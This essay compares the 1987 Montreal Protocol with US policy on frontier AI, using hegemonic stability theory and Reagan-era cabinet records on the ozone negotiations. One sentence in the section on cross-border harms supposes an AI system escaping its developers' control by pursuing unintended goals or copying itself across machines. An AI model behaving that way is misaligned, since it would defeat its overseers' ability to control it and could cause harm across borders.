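# United States leadership on ozone and its pursuit of AI dominance

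## The two cases in outline

The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted on 16 September 1987, is an international treaty limiting ozone-destroying chemicals. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans for half a century. Although the United States was a leading producer, the Reagan administration led the negotiation of binding cuts, despite opposition within its own cabinet. Since 2023 the United States has led in another technology whose dangers cross borders, artificial intelligence (AI), and its policy has increasingly emphasized staying ahead of China. Some political scientists hold that countries cooperate most readily when one dominant state supplies or enforces the rules, a claim known as hegemonic stability theory. The two cases are a natural pair for testing it.

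### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, more than 10 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light from the sun. When the layer thins, more of that light reaches the ground. In *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, Andersen, Rockström and colleagues report that this causes more skin cancer and cataracts, weakens immune systems, and damages crops and wild ecosystems.

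CFCs do their harm because they are so stable. Chemists invented them in 1928 to replace more hazardous substances in household refrigeration, and near the ground they react with almost nothing. As NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains, they circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades until they reach the upper stratosphere, where ultraviolet light finally breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. In the simplest version of what follows, the chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, then loses it again to a stray oxygen atom:

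Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

After destroying an ozone molecule, the chlorine atom returns to its original form and can destroy another. A trace gas can therefore do a lot of damage.

The loss is worst over Antarctica because of its weather. Each winter a ring of wind, the polar vortex, traps very cold air over the continent, and clouds form in that air. Chlorine, along with bromine from related chemicals, reacts with the cloud particles and sets off rapid ozone destruction in the southern spring, according to NOAA (2026), the US government's atmospheric agency. Scientists call an area an "ozone hole" when the total ozone between the ground and space falls below 220 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer about two millimetres thick at ground-level temperature and pressure.

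CFCs last long enough to spread through the whole atmosphere, including over Antarctica, where nobody makes them. A can of hairspray in Ohio and a refrigerator in Osaka therefore add to the same stock of chlorine. Ozone-depleted polar air also mixes with air from lower latitudes and thins the layer there. A country that gives up CFCs gives every country, including itself, a little protection, while a country that keeps using them still benefits from the cuts others make. Economists call an intact ozone layer a public good because everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to keep it.

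### From the aerosol ban to the Protocol

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland gave the first warning that CFCs could seriously deplete stratospheric ozone and called for a boycott of CFC spray cans. Consumers in North America and Scandinavia joined the boycott with some enthusiasm. Andersen and colleagues credit it with moving manufacturers to substitutes before governments acted. In 1978, the United States banned most CFC aerosols, and Canada, Denmark, Japan, Norway, Sweden and Taiwan also banned or restricted sales.

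These measures held world emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals roughly flat from 1975 to 1984. Emissions did not fall because the national bans covered only one product, and producers made up for the lost aerosol sales by promoting other uses, such as solvents for the electronics and aerospace industries. Emissions rose steeply again from 1985 to 1987.

Diplomats had meanwhile been working slowly on a treaty. In 1977 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) convened a meeting that agreed a plan of action on the ozone layer. In 1980 Norway hosted a group of like-minded governments, including the United States, which decided to push for a convention. Drafting began in January 1982, but the drafters could not agree on controls. According to *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), published by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, they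 settled instead for a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention of March 1985. The convention committed its members to cooperate and to develop further measures but required no cuts. The Toronto Group (Canada, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States) put forward a companion resolution calling for talks on a substantive protocol.

Most of the world heard of the ozone hole only after the Vienna Convention. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley had fallen dramatically. NASA's satellites then showed that the thinning covered the continent. The lowest reading over Antarctica fell from 194 Dobson units in 1979 to 124 in 1985. Farman was confident that CFCs were responsible, though this was still an informed guess. The order of events matters for drawing lessons, because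 governments had already agreed to negotiate when this alarming evidence arrived, and they had a convention to which they could attach the cuts.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to freeze their production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them to 80 percent of those levels, and then to half by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries had a later timetable. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and it required members to review the controls at least every four years based on new scientific and technical reports. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it at the outset, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989.

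Only a few governments had to agree for this to work. The Stimson Center reports that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's production and use of CFCs. Most of the rest belonged to other industrial economies, chiefly in Western Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union. By one count, only 15 manufacturers made ozone-depleting chemicals. The American share was large enough that no serious agreement could leave the United States out. But if only American factories had closed, about two-thirds of world output would have continued, and the ozone layer would have kept thinning.

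### What the treaty has achieved

Halving CFCs would not have been enough to repair the ozone layer, and the members went further. They have amended the Protocol five times, adding chemicals to the list and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the changeover in developing countries. They have also repeatedly brought the phase-out dates forward. Every country has now joined. About 99 percent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances are gone from production and use, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026).

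The atmosphere responds much more slowly, since the CFCs of the 1980s are still there. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to the levels before the hole. It also cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projects that, if present policies continue, ozone will return to 1980 levels by about 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Antarctic recovery may come later than that. According to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, a news report from November 2026, researchers expect the hole to recover by the 2070s. The full text of the 2026 assessment, due at the end of the year according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), will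 supersede the 2022 figures.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to how well the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The chemistry had barely changed between the two, and NOAA's scientists attribute the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually strong polar vortex. Comparing the same hole with how large it would have been with more chlorine in the air gives better evidence for the treaty. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research team, estimates that the 2026 hole, which peaked at 10.5 million square miles, would have been one to two million square miles larger at the chemical levels of 2000.

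Not everyone has always complied with the treaty, and the case of CFC-11, banned since 2010, is a fair example of how the treaty works when someone cheats. In 2018 scientists reported that instruments in the open air had detected unexpected emissions of the substance. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaigning group, traced them to illegal production in China. The Chinese government had to answer for the violation and took some steps against the producers.

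### Frontier AI and who builds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These models write, program, analyse data and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Unlike CFC-11, which is the same molecule it was in 1987, a model at the frontier one year may be unremarkable the next. A rule that names today's systems will therefore soon fail to cover the most capable ones.

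Developers train these systems on very large amounts of data, using thousands of specialised chips. The chips and the data centres that house them are called compute. Compute is expensive, which keeps the number of serious developers small. In 2023 the researcher Lennart Heim guessed that fewer than a hundred actors worldwide, and perhaps only thirty, could assemble enough of it to train a leading model, though far fewer have done so.

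*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces safety grades that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, gave to seven leading developers in the summer of 2025. Five were American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) and two were Chinese (Zhipu AI and DeepSeek). The best grade for preparation for extreme risks from future systems was a D, and three of the American companies and both Chinese ones received an F. An advocacy group's grades are not neutral, and these cover only 2025, but they give little reason to think that developers in either country were adequately prepared for such risks.

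American companies are ahead of Chinese ones, but the size of the gap depends on whether one measures it by scores on a common test, the months before a Chinese model matches an American one, or the compute available to each country. These measures can move in opposite directions, because a country short of chips may keep up on test scores by using its chips more efficiently. The situation differs from that of 1987, when no producer of CFCs thought of its output as a lead over a rival that a treaty might take away.

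### Which harms cross borders

Many of the harms of AI stay within one country. A biased hiring system, for example, injures job applicants in the country where it is used, and that country's courts and regulators can deal with it. The case for an international treaty rests on harms that cross borders, and Grey and Segerie describe several. AI systems could help someone design a new pathogen, which would spread by infection. They could automate attacks on banks or power grids over networks that cross borders. A system could also escape its developers' control by pursuing goals they never intended or by copying itself from machine to machine. Nobody has yet seen such a loss of control cause harm on a catastrophic scale, and researchers disagree about how likely that is.

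Safety against such harms somewhat resembles protection of the ozone layer. Everyone gains when a developer takes care, but each developer would rather leave the work to the others. Grey and Segerie describe this free-riding and a second pressure, which was much weaker in the ozone case. A developer that skips safety tests can release its product sooner and take customers from those that run them. The others then cut back too, and all end up with less safety than they wanted and roughly the same competitive positions.

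The two cases differ in how much harm a few holdouts can do. Damage to the ozone layer builds up with each tonne emitted, so a treaty that stops nine-tenths of emissions prevents most of the harm, even if a few countries stay out. With an engineered pathogen or an uncontrolled AI system, a single developer outside the agreement might cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. If that is right, an AI treaty needs fuller participation than the Montreal Protocol did, and needs it sooner.

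### The ozone treaty as a precedent for AI

Grey and Segerie use the ozone story as an example of accidental harm. The makers of CFCs wanted better refrigerators and fire extinguishers, and damaged the ozone layer without knowing it. Other writers on AI draw on the remedy. The most ambitious example is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes a single international institution with a monopoly on advanced AI. Its member states would forbid everyone else to train models above a set amount of compute, and would enforce the ban through cloud providers and controls on chip sales. The consortium would work on safer designs and share the benefits among its members.

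Hausenloy and colleagues cite CFCs, among other precedents, to argue that "countries have come together to restrict the proliferation of dangerous technologies". Scientists found that the chemicals were making a hole in the ozone layer, countries agreed to phase them out, and industry moved to a safer substitute.

The ozone precedent supports a more modest plan than MAGIC. The Montreal Protocol began with a freeze and a halving over about a decade, and its members tightened it as they gained confidence, whereas MAGIC would begin with a prohibition. Substitutes also made the ozone agreement much easier, because a refrigerator still works with a different gas in it. The replacement gases that Hausenloy and colleagues mention, the HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the Protocol's members had to limit those as well. For AI, the equivalent would be a design that is safe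 and equally capable, but Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they have little empirical evidence for one. They expect safer approaches to perform worse, which gives unsafe ones an advantage in a competitive market.

Hausenloy and colleagues' account of "the international community" also leaves out the particular governments that tabled drafts and threatened to restrict trade in the 1980s. Norway and Sweden pressed early and the head of UNEP brokered much of the bargain, but the governments that wanted strong controls also included the United States, which had a third of the world's CFC business. The paper suggests that powerful states "like the U.S. and China" could champion its proposed consortium, perhaps starting with national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries. It expressly leaves aside whether this is politically feasible.

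An AI treaty would depend on a powerful state pushing for it and accepting its limits, as the United States did with the ozone treaty. The United States is again the state best placed to do this, but for now it is pursuing dominance in AI. If it will not push for a treaty, it is unclear which state would.

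## What hegemonic stability theory claims

The theory that cooperation needs a dominant state began as an explanation of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that a world economy in crisis does not stabilize itself, and that in the 1930s no country would stabilize it. According to Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade*, Kindleberger expected a leading country to buy goods that others have stopped buying, lend more when others lend less, help keep currencies stable, act as lender of last resort in a panic, and keep trade open.

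By the early 1930s Britain had given up this role. According to a 1973 Kirkus review of Kindleberger's book, the British government was worried about the pound and jobs at home, and had turned towards the Commonwealth. The United States had the larger economy but would not take over. Krasner (1976) writes in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* that the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930 set off a wave of protectionism in other countries. He adds that President Roosevelt took the dollar off gold in 1933, just before a London conference on the world's monetary troubles, which upset the assumptions behind the meeting.

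Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer—one stabilizer". *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008) quotes this line in its account of the origins of hegemonic stability theory. By that account, the theory generalised from only two periods of unusually open trade, one under British dominance in the late 1800s and the other under American dominance in the mid-1900s.

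Political scientists widened the claim from economic crises to international rules in general. As Keohane (1982) puts it in *The Demand for International Regimes*, strong regimes develop more easily when one state holds most of the power and tend to collapse when power fragments. A regime here means the rules, norms and procedures that governments expect one another to follow on a subject such as trade or money.

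### Why one state would pay for everybody

Kindleberger borrowed his reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, whose book *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) attacked the common assumption that a group with a shared interest would naturally act on it. Olson pointed out that if the growers of some crop all want a tariff, each of them will benefit from it whether or not he lobbies for it. Each therefore has a reason to leave the lobbying to the others, and the bigger the group, the more likely it is that nobody lobbies.

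Olson saw ways around this. A group can offer a private reward to members who take part, or it may contain one member that gains so much from the public good that it will provide all of it alone. Olson called the second kind of group privileged. Hegemonic stability theory treats the states of the world as a privileged group whenever they include a hegemon, a state powerful enough to set and uphold the rules largely on its own.

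Some invented numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose a public good is worth 100 to the world and costs 30 to supply. A state that receives 40 percent of the benefit gains 40, which exceeds 30, so it pays the whole bill and comes out 10 ahead. The other states receive 60 between them and pay nothing. In general, if B is the total benefit, C the cost and s a state's share of the benefit, that state will supply the good alone when

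s × B > C

which here means any share above 30 percent.

Now suppose that no state receives more than 20 percent of the benefit. A state that paid alone would spend 30 to gain at most 20, so no state pays, even though the world as a whole would be better off by 70. But two states that each receive 20 could split the bill, each paying 15 and coming out 5 ahead. A k-group is the smallest set of states that can profitably supply the good even if no other state contributes, and here k equals 2.

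The hegemon and the pair both gain 10 in total, but the pair is much more fragile. The state with 40 percent can go ahead whatever the others do. A state with 20 percent should pay its 15 only if it trusts its partner to pay too, because if the partner backs out, the state loses its money and gets no public good. Mutual payment and mutual refusal are both stable. If five states have 20 percent each, any two can provide the good, but every state would rather be one of the three that receive 20 for free than one of the two that gain 5, so they may argue for a long time about which two should pay.

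The same arithmetic explains which ally tends to contribute most to an alliance. Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, cited in Hausken and Plümper's *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (1996), argued that the largest ally usually bears a disproportionate share of the cost of a collective good. In the example, the leader receives 40 percent of the benefit and pays 100 percent of the cost. It may resent this, but it is still better off than without the good.

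### Where the leader's interest comes from

The 40 percent in the example is an assumption. Krasner tried to explain why the strongest state should care so much about the rules of trade. He assumed that governments pursue four goals (national income, economic growth, social stability and political power) and asked how open trade affects each in states of different sizes and levels of development.

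Open trade benefits a large, advanced economy in most respects. It raises the country's income, though proportionally less than a small country's. It causes little disruption at home, since foreign trade is a small part of the economy and skilled workers can change jobs fairly easily. It also increases the country's political power, because the country would lose less than its partners if trade stopped and can therefore threaten to stop it. Krasner concluded that open trade is most likely while a hegemon is rising. He expected closed trade in a world of a few very large states at unequal levels of development. The less developed states would fear for their industries and independence, and the advanced ones could not force them to open up unless they were much stronger militarily.

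Economic growth is the most complicated of the four goals. Krasner thought openness helps a large state grow as long as it keeps its technological edge. In the long run, the free movement of capital and technology may also give potential competitors the knowledge to build rival industries. A hegemon can therefore stop benefiting from a rule while it is still very powerful. Its interest also depends on the rule, and Krasner's reasoning about tariffs does not show that a leading state will want limits on a technology in which it leads.

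Krasner's hegemon acts in its own interest, as does that of Robert Gilpin, the other political scientist most closely associated with the early theory. Stone and colleagues describe Gilpin's view as the darker version, in which dominant powers build international institutions and fill them with their own interests. Critics sometimes forget that Gilpin also limited the claim. In a passage that Mansfield quotes, he said that a liberal market system needs a hegemon, a liberal ideology and common interests among states. He therefore saw hegemony as necessary but not sufficient, so a strong regime that arose without a dominant state would refute him, but a dominant state that builds nothing does not.

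### Paying for the good or making others pay

Kindleberger's stabiliser acts on everyone's behalf at its own expense, whereas Gilpin's dominant power imposes its preferences on others. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, argued that writers had treated two theories with different implications as one. In the benevolent version, the leader bears the burden of providing the public good, while in the coercive version it makes the others contribute.

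In the example above, the benevolent hegemon pays 30 and comes out 10 ahead. If it can make every state pay in proportion to its benefit, the hegemon's bill falls to 12 and its net gain rises to 28, so it would be worth spending up to 18 on threats and inducements. Coercion also allows a state to lead when its interest is too small for it to pay alone. A state that receives 25 percent of the benefit would refuse to pay 30 to get 25. If it could make the others pay their shares, it would owe only 7.5 and gain 17.5, minus the cost of coercion.

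The other states may not mind much, since in the proportional case they receive 60 and pay 18. But a hegemon that can collect 18 from them may be able to collect 50, which is more than the good costs, and they would still be slightly better off than without it. According to Stone and colleagues, the political scientist John Conybeare argued that hegemons may have the strongest incentives of any state to exploit the weak. Joanne Gowa, a political scientist who defended parts of the theory, answered that a hegemon that expects to deal with the same states for years has a reputation to protect.

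Krasner describes symbolic, military and economic methods that governments have used to get others to open their trade. Other countries copied Britain's free trade partly because Britain was rich. Britain also forced India into the world economy. Its repeal of the Corn Laws, the duties that had protected British farmers, gave continental grain growers a reason to favour free trade. After 1945 the United States used its economic leverage over Britain to end the trade preferences that Britain and its empire gave one another. American military protection gave the other industrial market economies what Krasner calls an "overwhelming incentive" to accept an open system.

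Krasner thought that economic means mattered most and that force was an inefficient way to change another country's economic policy. In his view, the most useful tool was access to the leader's large home market, which it could offer as a reward. The leader could also withhold grants, or compete ruinously with a weaker state in other countries' markets.

Even at its height, Britain could not influence the trade policy of the country that would have mattered most, the United States. The American economy was larger than the British one by 1860, and the United States kept its high tariffs throughout the nineteenth century.

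### What the critics attacked

Snidal objected that both versions of the theory assume that the issue at stake is a public good and that states cannot act collectively without a hegemon. He thought the first assumption limited the cases the theory applies to, and that the second would often be false even in those cases.

Free trade, the theory's main example, fits the definition of a public good rather badly. Hausken and Plümper summarise Conybeare's two reasons. A country can use tariffs or quotas to keep a particular foreigner out of its market, so outsiders do not automatically benefit. States also compete for the benefits, and one state's gain may come partly at another's expense. If the leader can shut out anyone who refuses to contribute, the free-rider problem largely disappears, and so does the need for a hegemon.

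Stone and colleagues treat the exclusion of free riders as a matter of degree. It is usually possible, but how difficult it is matters. Members of a trade pact can exclude outsiders fairly easily, but countries that cut carbon dioxide emissions cannot keep the benefits to themselves. The ozone layer is similar to the climate, so the Montreal Protocol is in this respect a fairer test of the theory than trade.

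In 1989 Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that the critics had overstated their case. She argued that the assumptions they attacked are useful because they capture real barriers to free trade. For example, each government's best policy depends on what the others do, and governments know more about their own conduct than about anyone else's. She also pointed to the cost of enforcement. Whoever punishes a country for breaking a trade agreement bears a cost, while all the other members enjoy the better behaviour that follows. Enforcement is therefore itself a public good, and Olson's problem returns even where the trade benefits are private. This seems a good answer to Conybeare, at least for agreements that are expensive to police. Gowa thought the theory's worst flaw was its neglect of the politics of trade between states that have no authority above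 them.

Snidal's other objection is more serious because it nearly reverses the theory's prediction. Using simple formal models, he concluded that a hegemon's decline may leave the world better off than it was at the hegemon's peak, with the costs and benefits spread more fairly.

Extending the earlier example, again with invented numbers that are not Snidal's, shows how it could happen. Suppose the good comes in two instalments that cost 30 each. The first is worth 100 to the world and the second 70. A hegemon that receives 40 percent of the benefit buys the first but not the second, which would bring it only 28. A second state that receives 25 percent enjoys the first instalment for free. It would refuse to split the cost of both instalments equally with the hegemon, because its net gain would fall from 25 to 12.5.

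Now suppose the hegemon shrinks until it too has 25 percent. Neither state will now pay alone, so the second state can no longer free-ride. If they split the cost of both instalments, each pays 30 and receives 42.5, for a net gain of 12.5. Otherwise, each gets nothing. The world's net gain rises from 70 to 110, and even the former hegemon does slightly better than before. Careful bargaining could have produced the second instalment before the decline if the second state had paid a small part of its cost, but that state had little reason to hurry while the hegemon was paying for the first.

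The danger in this example is that the two states fail to agree and the world also loses the first instalment, which the hegemon used to supply without negotiation. Hausken and Plümper illustrate this with a model of the United States, the European Community and Japan. They set the total value of a stable world economy at 10 and the cost to one state of providing it alone at 4.2, and they assume that each gains in proportion to the size of its economy. In 1960 the American economy made up about half of the rich world's, so the United States received 5 and was 0.8 ahead after paying the whole cost. By 1975 its share had fallen to 40 percent, and paying alone would have left it 0.2 behind.

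In the model, joint leadership in 1975 would still have gained the United States 0.7 and Europe 0.2, even with an added coordination cost of 2.4. But an outcome in which everyone waits for someone else to lead had also become stable, which it was not in 1960. Hausken and Plümper therefore expect a gap between the end of hegemony and the start of joint leadership, while the old leader and its former followers argue over how to divide the costs. The cost figures are assumptions, so the model illustrates how a handover could stall but isn't evidence that one did.

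Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argues that a group of great powers replaced the United States as hegemon in the mid-1970s and kept the liberal economic order going. If she is right, a small group of states, or k-group, can do a hegemon's job, although this one inherited an order that the United States had built.

The number of leaders may also affect what kind of agreement states reach. Stone and colleagues built a model in which the largest state proposes a coalition and a level of effort, and the other states decide whether to go along. A very dominant leader tends to invest in institutions and form a narrow coalition that contributes a lot, while a weaker leader tends to form a broader coalition that contributes little. Participation generally rises as the hegemon declines, so a long list of members may indicate a shallow agreement.

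### Regimes that outlast the state that built them

Keohane accepted that concentrated power helps to produce regimes, but he thought the theory explained only half of what happens. In his 1982 article he listed three things it could not explain. Regimes often change years after the balance of power has shifted. Some institutions last much longer than others in the same field. There were also far more regimes in his own day than in the nineteenth century, when Britain was supposedly a hegemon.

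He argued, in economic terms, that the theory deals with the supply of regimes and ignores the demand for them. Governments want regimes because they make it easier to bargain and to predict how others will behave. In his view, a regime works more like a long-term contract than a government. Members often bend and renegotiate its rules, but they stay because they value knowing roughly what to expect from one another.

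Keohane developed the argument in *After Hegemony* (1984). Stone and colleagues read him as arguing that institutions are themselves the public good that hegemons provide. Once institutions exist, they make it easier for governments to adjust their policies to one another, and they can keep doing so after the hegemon has weakened. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (2016), Keohane recalls believing at the time that the United States had already lost the ability to make and enforce the rules of the world economy. He also expected American "egoism" to make the country less willing to invest in leadership, but he still thought cooperation could persist.

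A regime may even begin to work against the state that created it. According to *The lack of a Big Bully* (van Ham, 1992), other scholars expected a hegemon simply to leave such a regime, but Keohane and his co-author Joseph Nye thought its interests would by then be so entangled with those of the other members that leaving would probably hurt it in the long run. Van Ham adds that a former hegemon would most likely lack the power and the will to build a replacement by itself. Keohane's argument is therefore stronger on keeping a regime alive than on founding one, which is what an AI treaty would require.

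### The evidence from trade

Krasner was the first to say frankly how well the theory fitted the facts. He measured the openness of trade by tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and the share of trade within regional blocs. He then compared these measures with the relative economic strength of Britain and the United States over six periods.

| Period | Leading economy | Trade | Does the theory explain it? |
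|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Opening | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain, in relative decline | Closing modestly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, still declining | Opening | Not fully |
| 1919–1939 | United States, rising | Closing | Not fully |
| 1945–1960 | United States, dominant | Opening | Yes |
| 1960 to the early 1970s | United States, in relative decline | No clear turn to closure | Not fully |

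Krasner's theory fits only three of the six periods he chose himself, which is a poor result. Keohane (1997) makes the same criticism in *Problematic Lucidity*, but credits Krasner with stating the question so clearly that others spent years working on it.

The periods that don't fit the theory are still informative. Between 1900 and 1913 British leadership was fading, but the monetary system centred on London still worked, and European loans passed through it to pay for growing trade. Keohane's argument about institutions would imply this kind of lag. Between the wars the United States had the strongest economy but made little effort to open trade until the mid-1930s. It was strong enough to try, though Krasner allows that it may not have been strong enough to succeed. Its share of world trade was only 26 percent larger than the next country's, whereas Britain's share in the late nineteenth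 century had been about twice the next country's.

Later tests did not settle the question. Stone and colleagues describe the results for trade as mixed and regard the theory as "rather thoroughly discredited", though they add that the distribution of power plainly matters and that the field needs a better account of how. Keohane was more favorable in 1997, noting that Krasner's theory corresponds with the findings of Mansfield's 1994 statistical study of power and trade.

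Scholars disagree about what counts as hegemony. Mansfield points out that some consider only economic strength, while others include military power or cultural influence. Keohane reported that by 1982 researchers were already questioning whether Britain had ever been a hegemon in any meaningful sense. Mansfield preferred an index of how unevenly capabilities are spread among the major powers, which avoids having to decide whether a given state is a hegemon. Tests based on hegemony and tests based on the concentration of capabilities may easily produce different results from the same history.

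The trade record therefore only weakly supports the claim that hegemony produces cooperation, and Snidal's and Keohane's arguments give good reasons to expect the claim to fail often. The theory is still a useful guide to what a state must have and do before it can lead, and the cases where the theory fails are especially helpful for working this out.

### Four conditions for leadership

Taken together, the versions of the theory suggest four conditions for a state to lead others into binding limits: the capacity to lead, an interest in the limits, a domestic decision to lead, and the means to move others. This list is an interpretation of the theory. Each condition applies to ozone in the 1980s and to AI today.

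Capacity means relative strength in the relevant field. Van Ham recalls that Keohane and Nye likened world politics to a casino in which each table has its own rules and a player loses many of his chips when he moves them between tables. A large navy, for example, is not much help in a negotiation about refrigerants. For ozone, the obvious measure is a country's share of CFC production and use, and for AI it is the country's share of the leading developers and of the compute they need.

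Under the inequality in the provision model, the leading state has an interest in limits only if it gains more from them than it loses, or at least more than the part of the loss that it cannot pass on to others. Krasner's point about technology concerns the losses. If a limit would take away the leader's edge over a rival, that loss counts against the limit, however much the leader would gain from safety.

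Early versions of the theory largely ignored how a national interest becomes policy. The political scientist David Lake, quoted by Mansfield, objected that the theory does not explain how a country's position in the world leads to a decision by its government. Krasner had already needed to amend his own argument for this reason. He concluded that in both Britain and the United States, groups that had grown strong under earlier policies stopped the government from changing course when the national interest changed. American tariff policy between the world wars shows that a state can have the power to lead and still decline to use it.

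In 1860 Britain had the capacity, a strong interest in free trade and a government committed to it, but it lacked the means to move the United States, which had the larger economy. Such means include market access, money, threats and the example of success. They work only on states that need something the leader has, so the leader needs influence over the particular states whose cooperation the agreement requires.

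The conditions can partly make up for one another, though capacity cannot make up for a government's decision not to lead. A leader with a very large interest can pay for the good itself and needs little power over others, if its own effort is enough to supply the good. A leader with a smaller interest can still succeed if it is good at making others contribute.

Someone could use a list like this to explain away any failure by claiming afterwards that one of the conditions must have been missing. Judging each condition on evidence other than the outcome guards against this. Production figures can establish capacity, and the cost and benefit estimates that officials had at the time can establish interest. The record of arguments inside the government shows whether it decided to lead, and the trade and technology that other countries stood to lose show how much leverage it had over them.

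## How the Reagan administration came to back binding cuts

By June 1987, eleven departments and White House offices had taken positions on how far the ozone treaty should go, and only two wanted what Reagan eventually chose. The State Department and the Reagan Library have released many of the memos that officials exchanged about the decision in 1986 and 1987. The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute in Washington that collects declassified documents, has published a set of them with commentary.

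### The State Department's mandate

On 28 November 1986, the State Department used a procedure called Circular 175 to give the American delegation the formal authority it needed to negotiate an ozone treaty. Ralph Bledsoe, a White House official, later summarised the delegation's three aims in a memo in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone* file. The delegation was to seek an early freeze on emissions of the worst chemicals, followed by scheduled cuts, which "could be as much as 95%", until emissions ended in all but a few uses that had no commercial substitute. It was also to seek regular scientific reviews that could change the schedule or the list of chemicals.

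The State Department wanted a treaty partly to protect American companies. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) might soon have to restrict CFCs at home, and American firms would bear costs that their foreign competitors did not. Avoiding this was "an important goal" in the original request for authority, which Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, attached to his briefing paper *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987). Benedick recalled in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that Secretary of State George Shultz and his assistant secretary John Negroponte had given him the job in 1985.

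According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), before the talks began Benedick used a workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, to help persuade sceptical industry representatives that the threat was real and that they should accept an international agreement. The main industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, had opposed all controls until September 1986, when it supported a global limit on the growth of CFC production capacity.

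The State Department had needed some persuading too. Allen Wallis, the under secretary who approved the negotiating authority, had tried to stop the process a year and a half earlier. According to *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019), he advised Shultz in 1985 not to let the delegation accept the Vienna Convention, because he expected it to lead to international regulation that would undermine Reagan's deregulation at home.

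Other departments had also agreed to the negotiating position, but often only through their staff, which became a problem once the talks grew serious. In February 1987, a few days before the second round, a White House Fellow named Paul Gigot sent a colleague a memo expressing "serious doubts" about how the State Department and EPA were leading the policy. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he questioned whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down. He preferred a freeze to a 95 percent cut, and warned that the administration might find itself allied with Germany's Green Party.

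Gigot had a point about procedure, since few cabinet secretaries had examined a position that could eventually end most uses of a major industrial chemical. Other officials doubted the plan would work. In one list of objections to EPA's plans, now in the Reagan Library (2024), they saw "little prospect" of getting other countries to join a protocol in 1987. They pointed out that the United States had banned CFC aerosols in the 1970s, that Europe was still using them, and that acting alone had not reduced emissions.

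### The council divides

In May several departments asked the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet-level body chaired by Attorney General Edwin Meese, to review the negotiating position. The council advised Reagan on domestic issues, and it had a claim to a say in the treaty because the United States would need new domestic regulations to carry it out.

By then the negotiators had a draft from the chairman of the April round. It proposed a freeze at 1986 levels within two years of the treaty's entry into force, followed by an automatic 20 percent cut two years later. It also offered two options for a further 30 percent cut, which would come either six years after entry into force if a majority of members confirmed it, or eight years after entry into force unless two-thirds of members voted to cancel it.

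The council met on 20 May. Shultz sent Wallis in his place, and Benedick was there to present the negotiations. The folder for the meeting, the Reagan Library's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), contains two papers that supported Benedick. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, objected that it was "quite late for a reversal". The Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical, had calculated by 15 May that the benefits of controls far exceeded the costs, but the meeting still settled nothing.

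The most determined opponents were the Interior Department, under Donald Hodel, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They questioned the science and the effect of cuts on American industry. Interior also argued that Europe and Japan should have to match the American aerosol ban before anybody scheduled further reductions. Negroponte (1987) pointed out in *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese* that the United States had proposed this four years earlier. Other countries had refused because Americans still used more CFCs per person than Europeans did, even without the aerosols, and because most of the CFCs already in the atmosphere came from American production.

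In late May, newspapers reported the quarrel and said that Hodel favoured "personal protection", meaning hats, sunglasses and sunscreen, over a treaty. Hodel denied proposing this, and *Reagan Administration Officials at First Dismissed the Ozone Hole* (Waxman, 2019) says only that he "reportedly" suggested it in a meeting. The cartoonist Herblock drew crops, farm animals and a boy fishing, all presumably in need of protection too. He added the advice to "just dig a hole" in case of nuclear war, according to *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration*.

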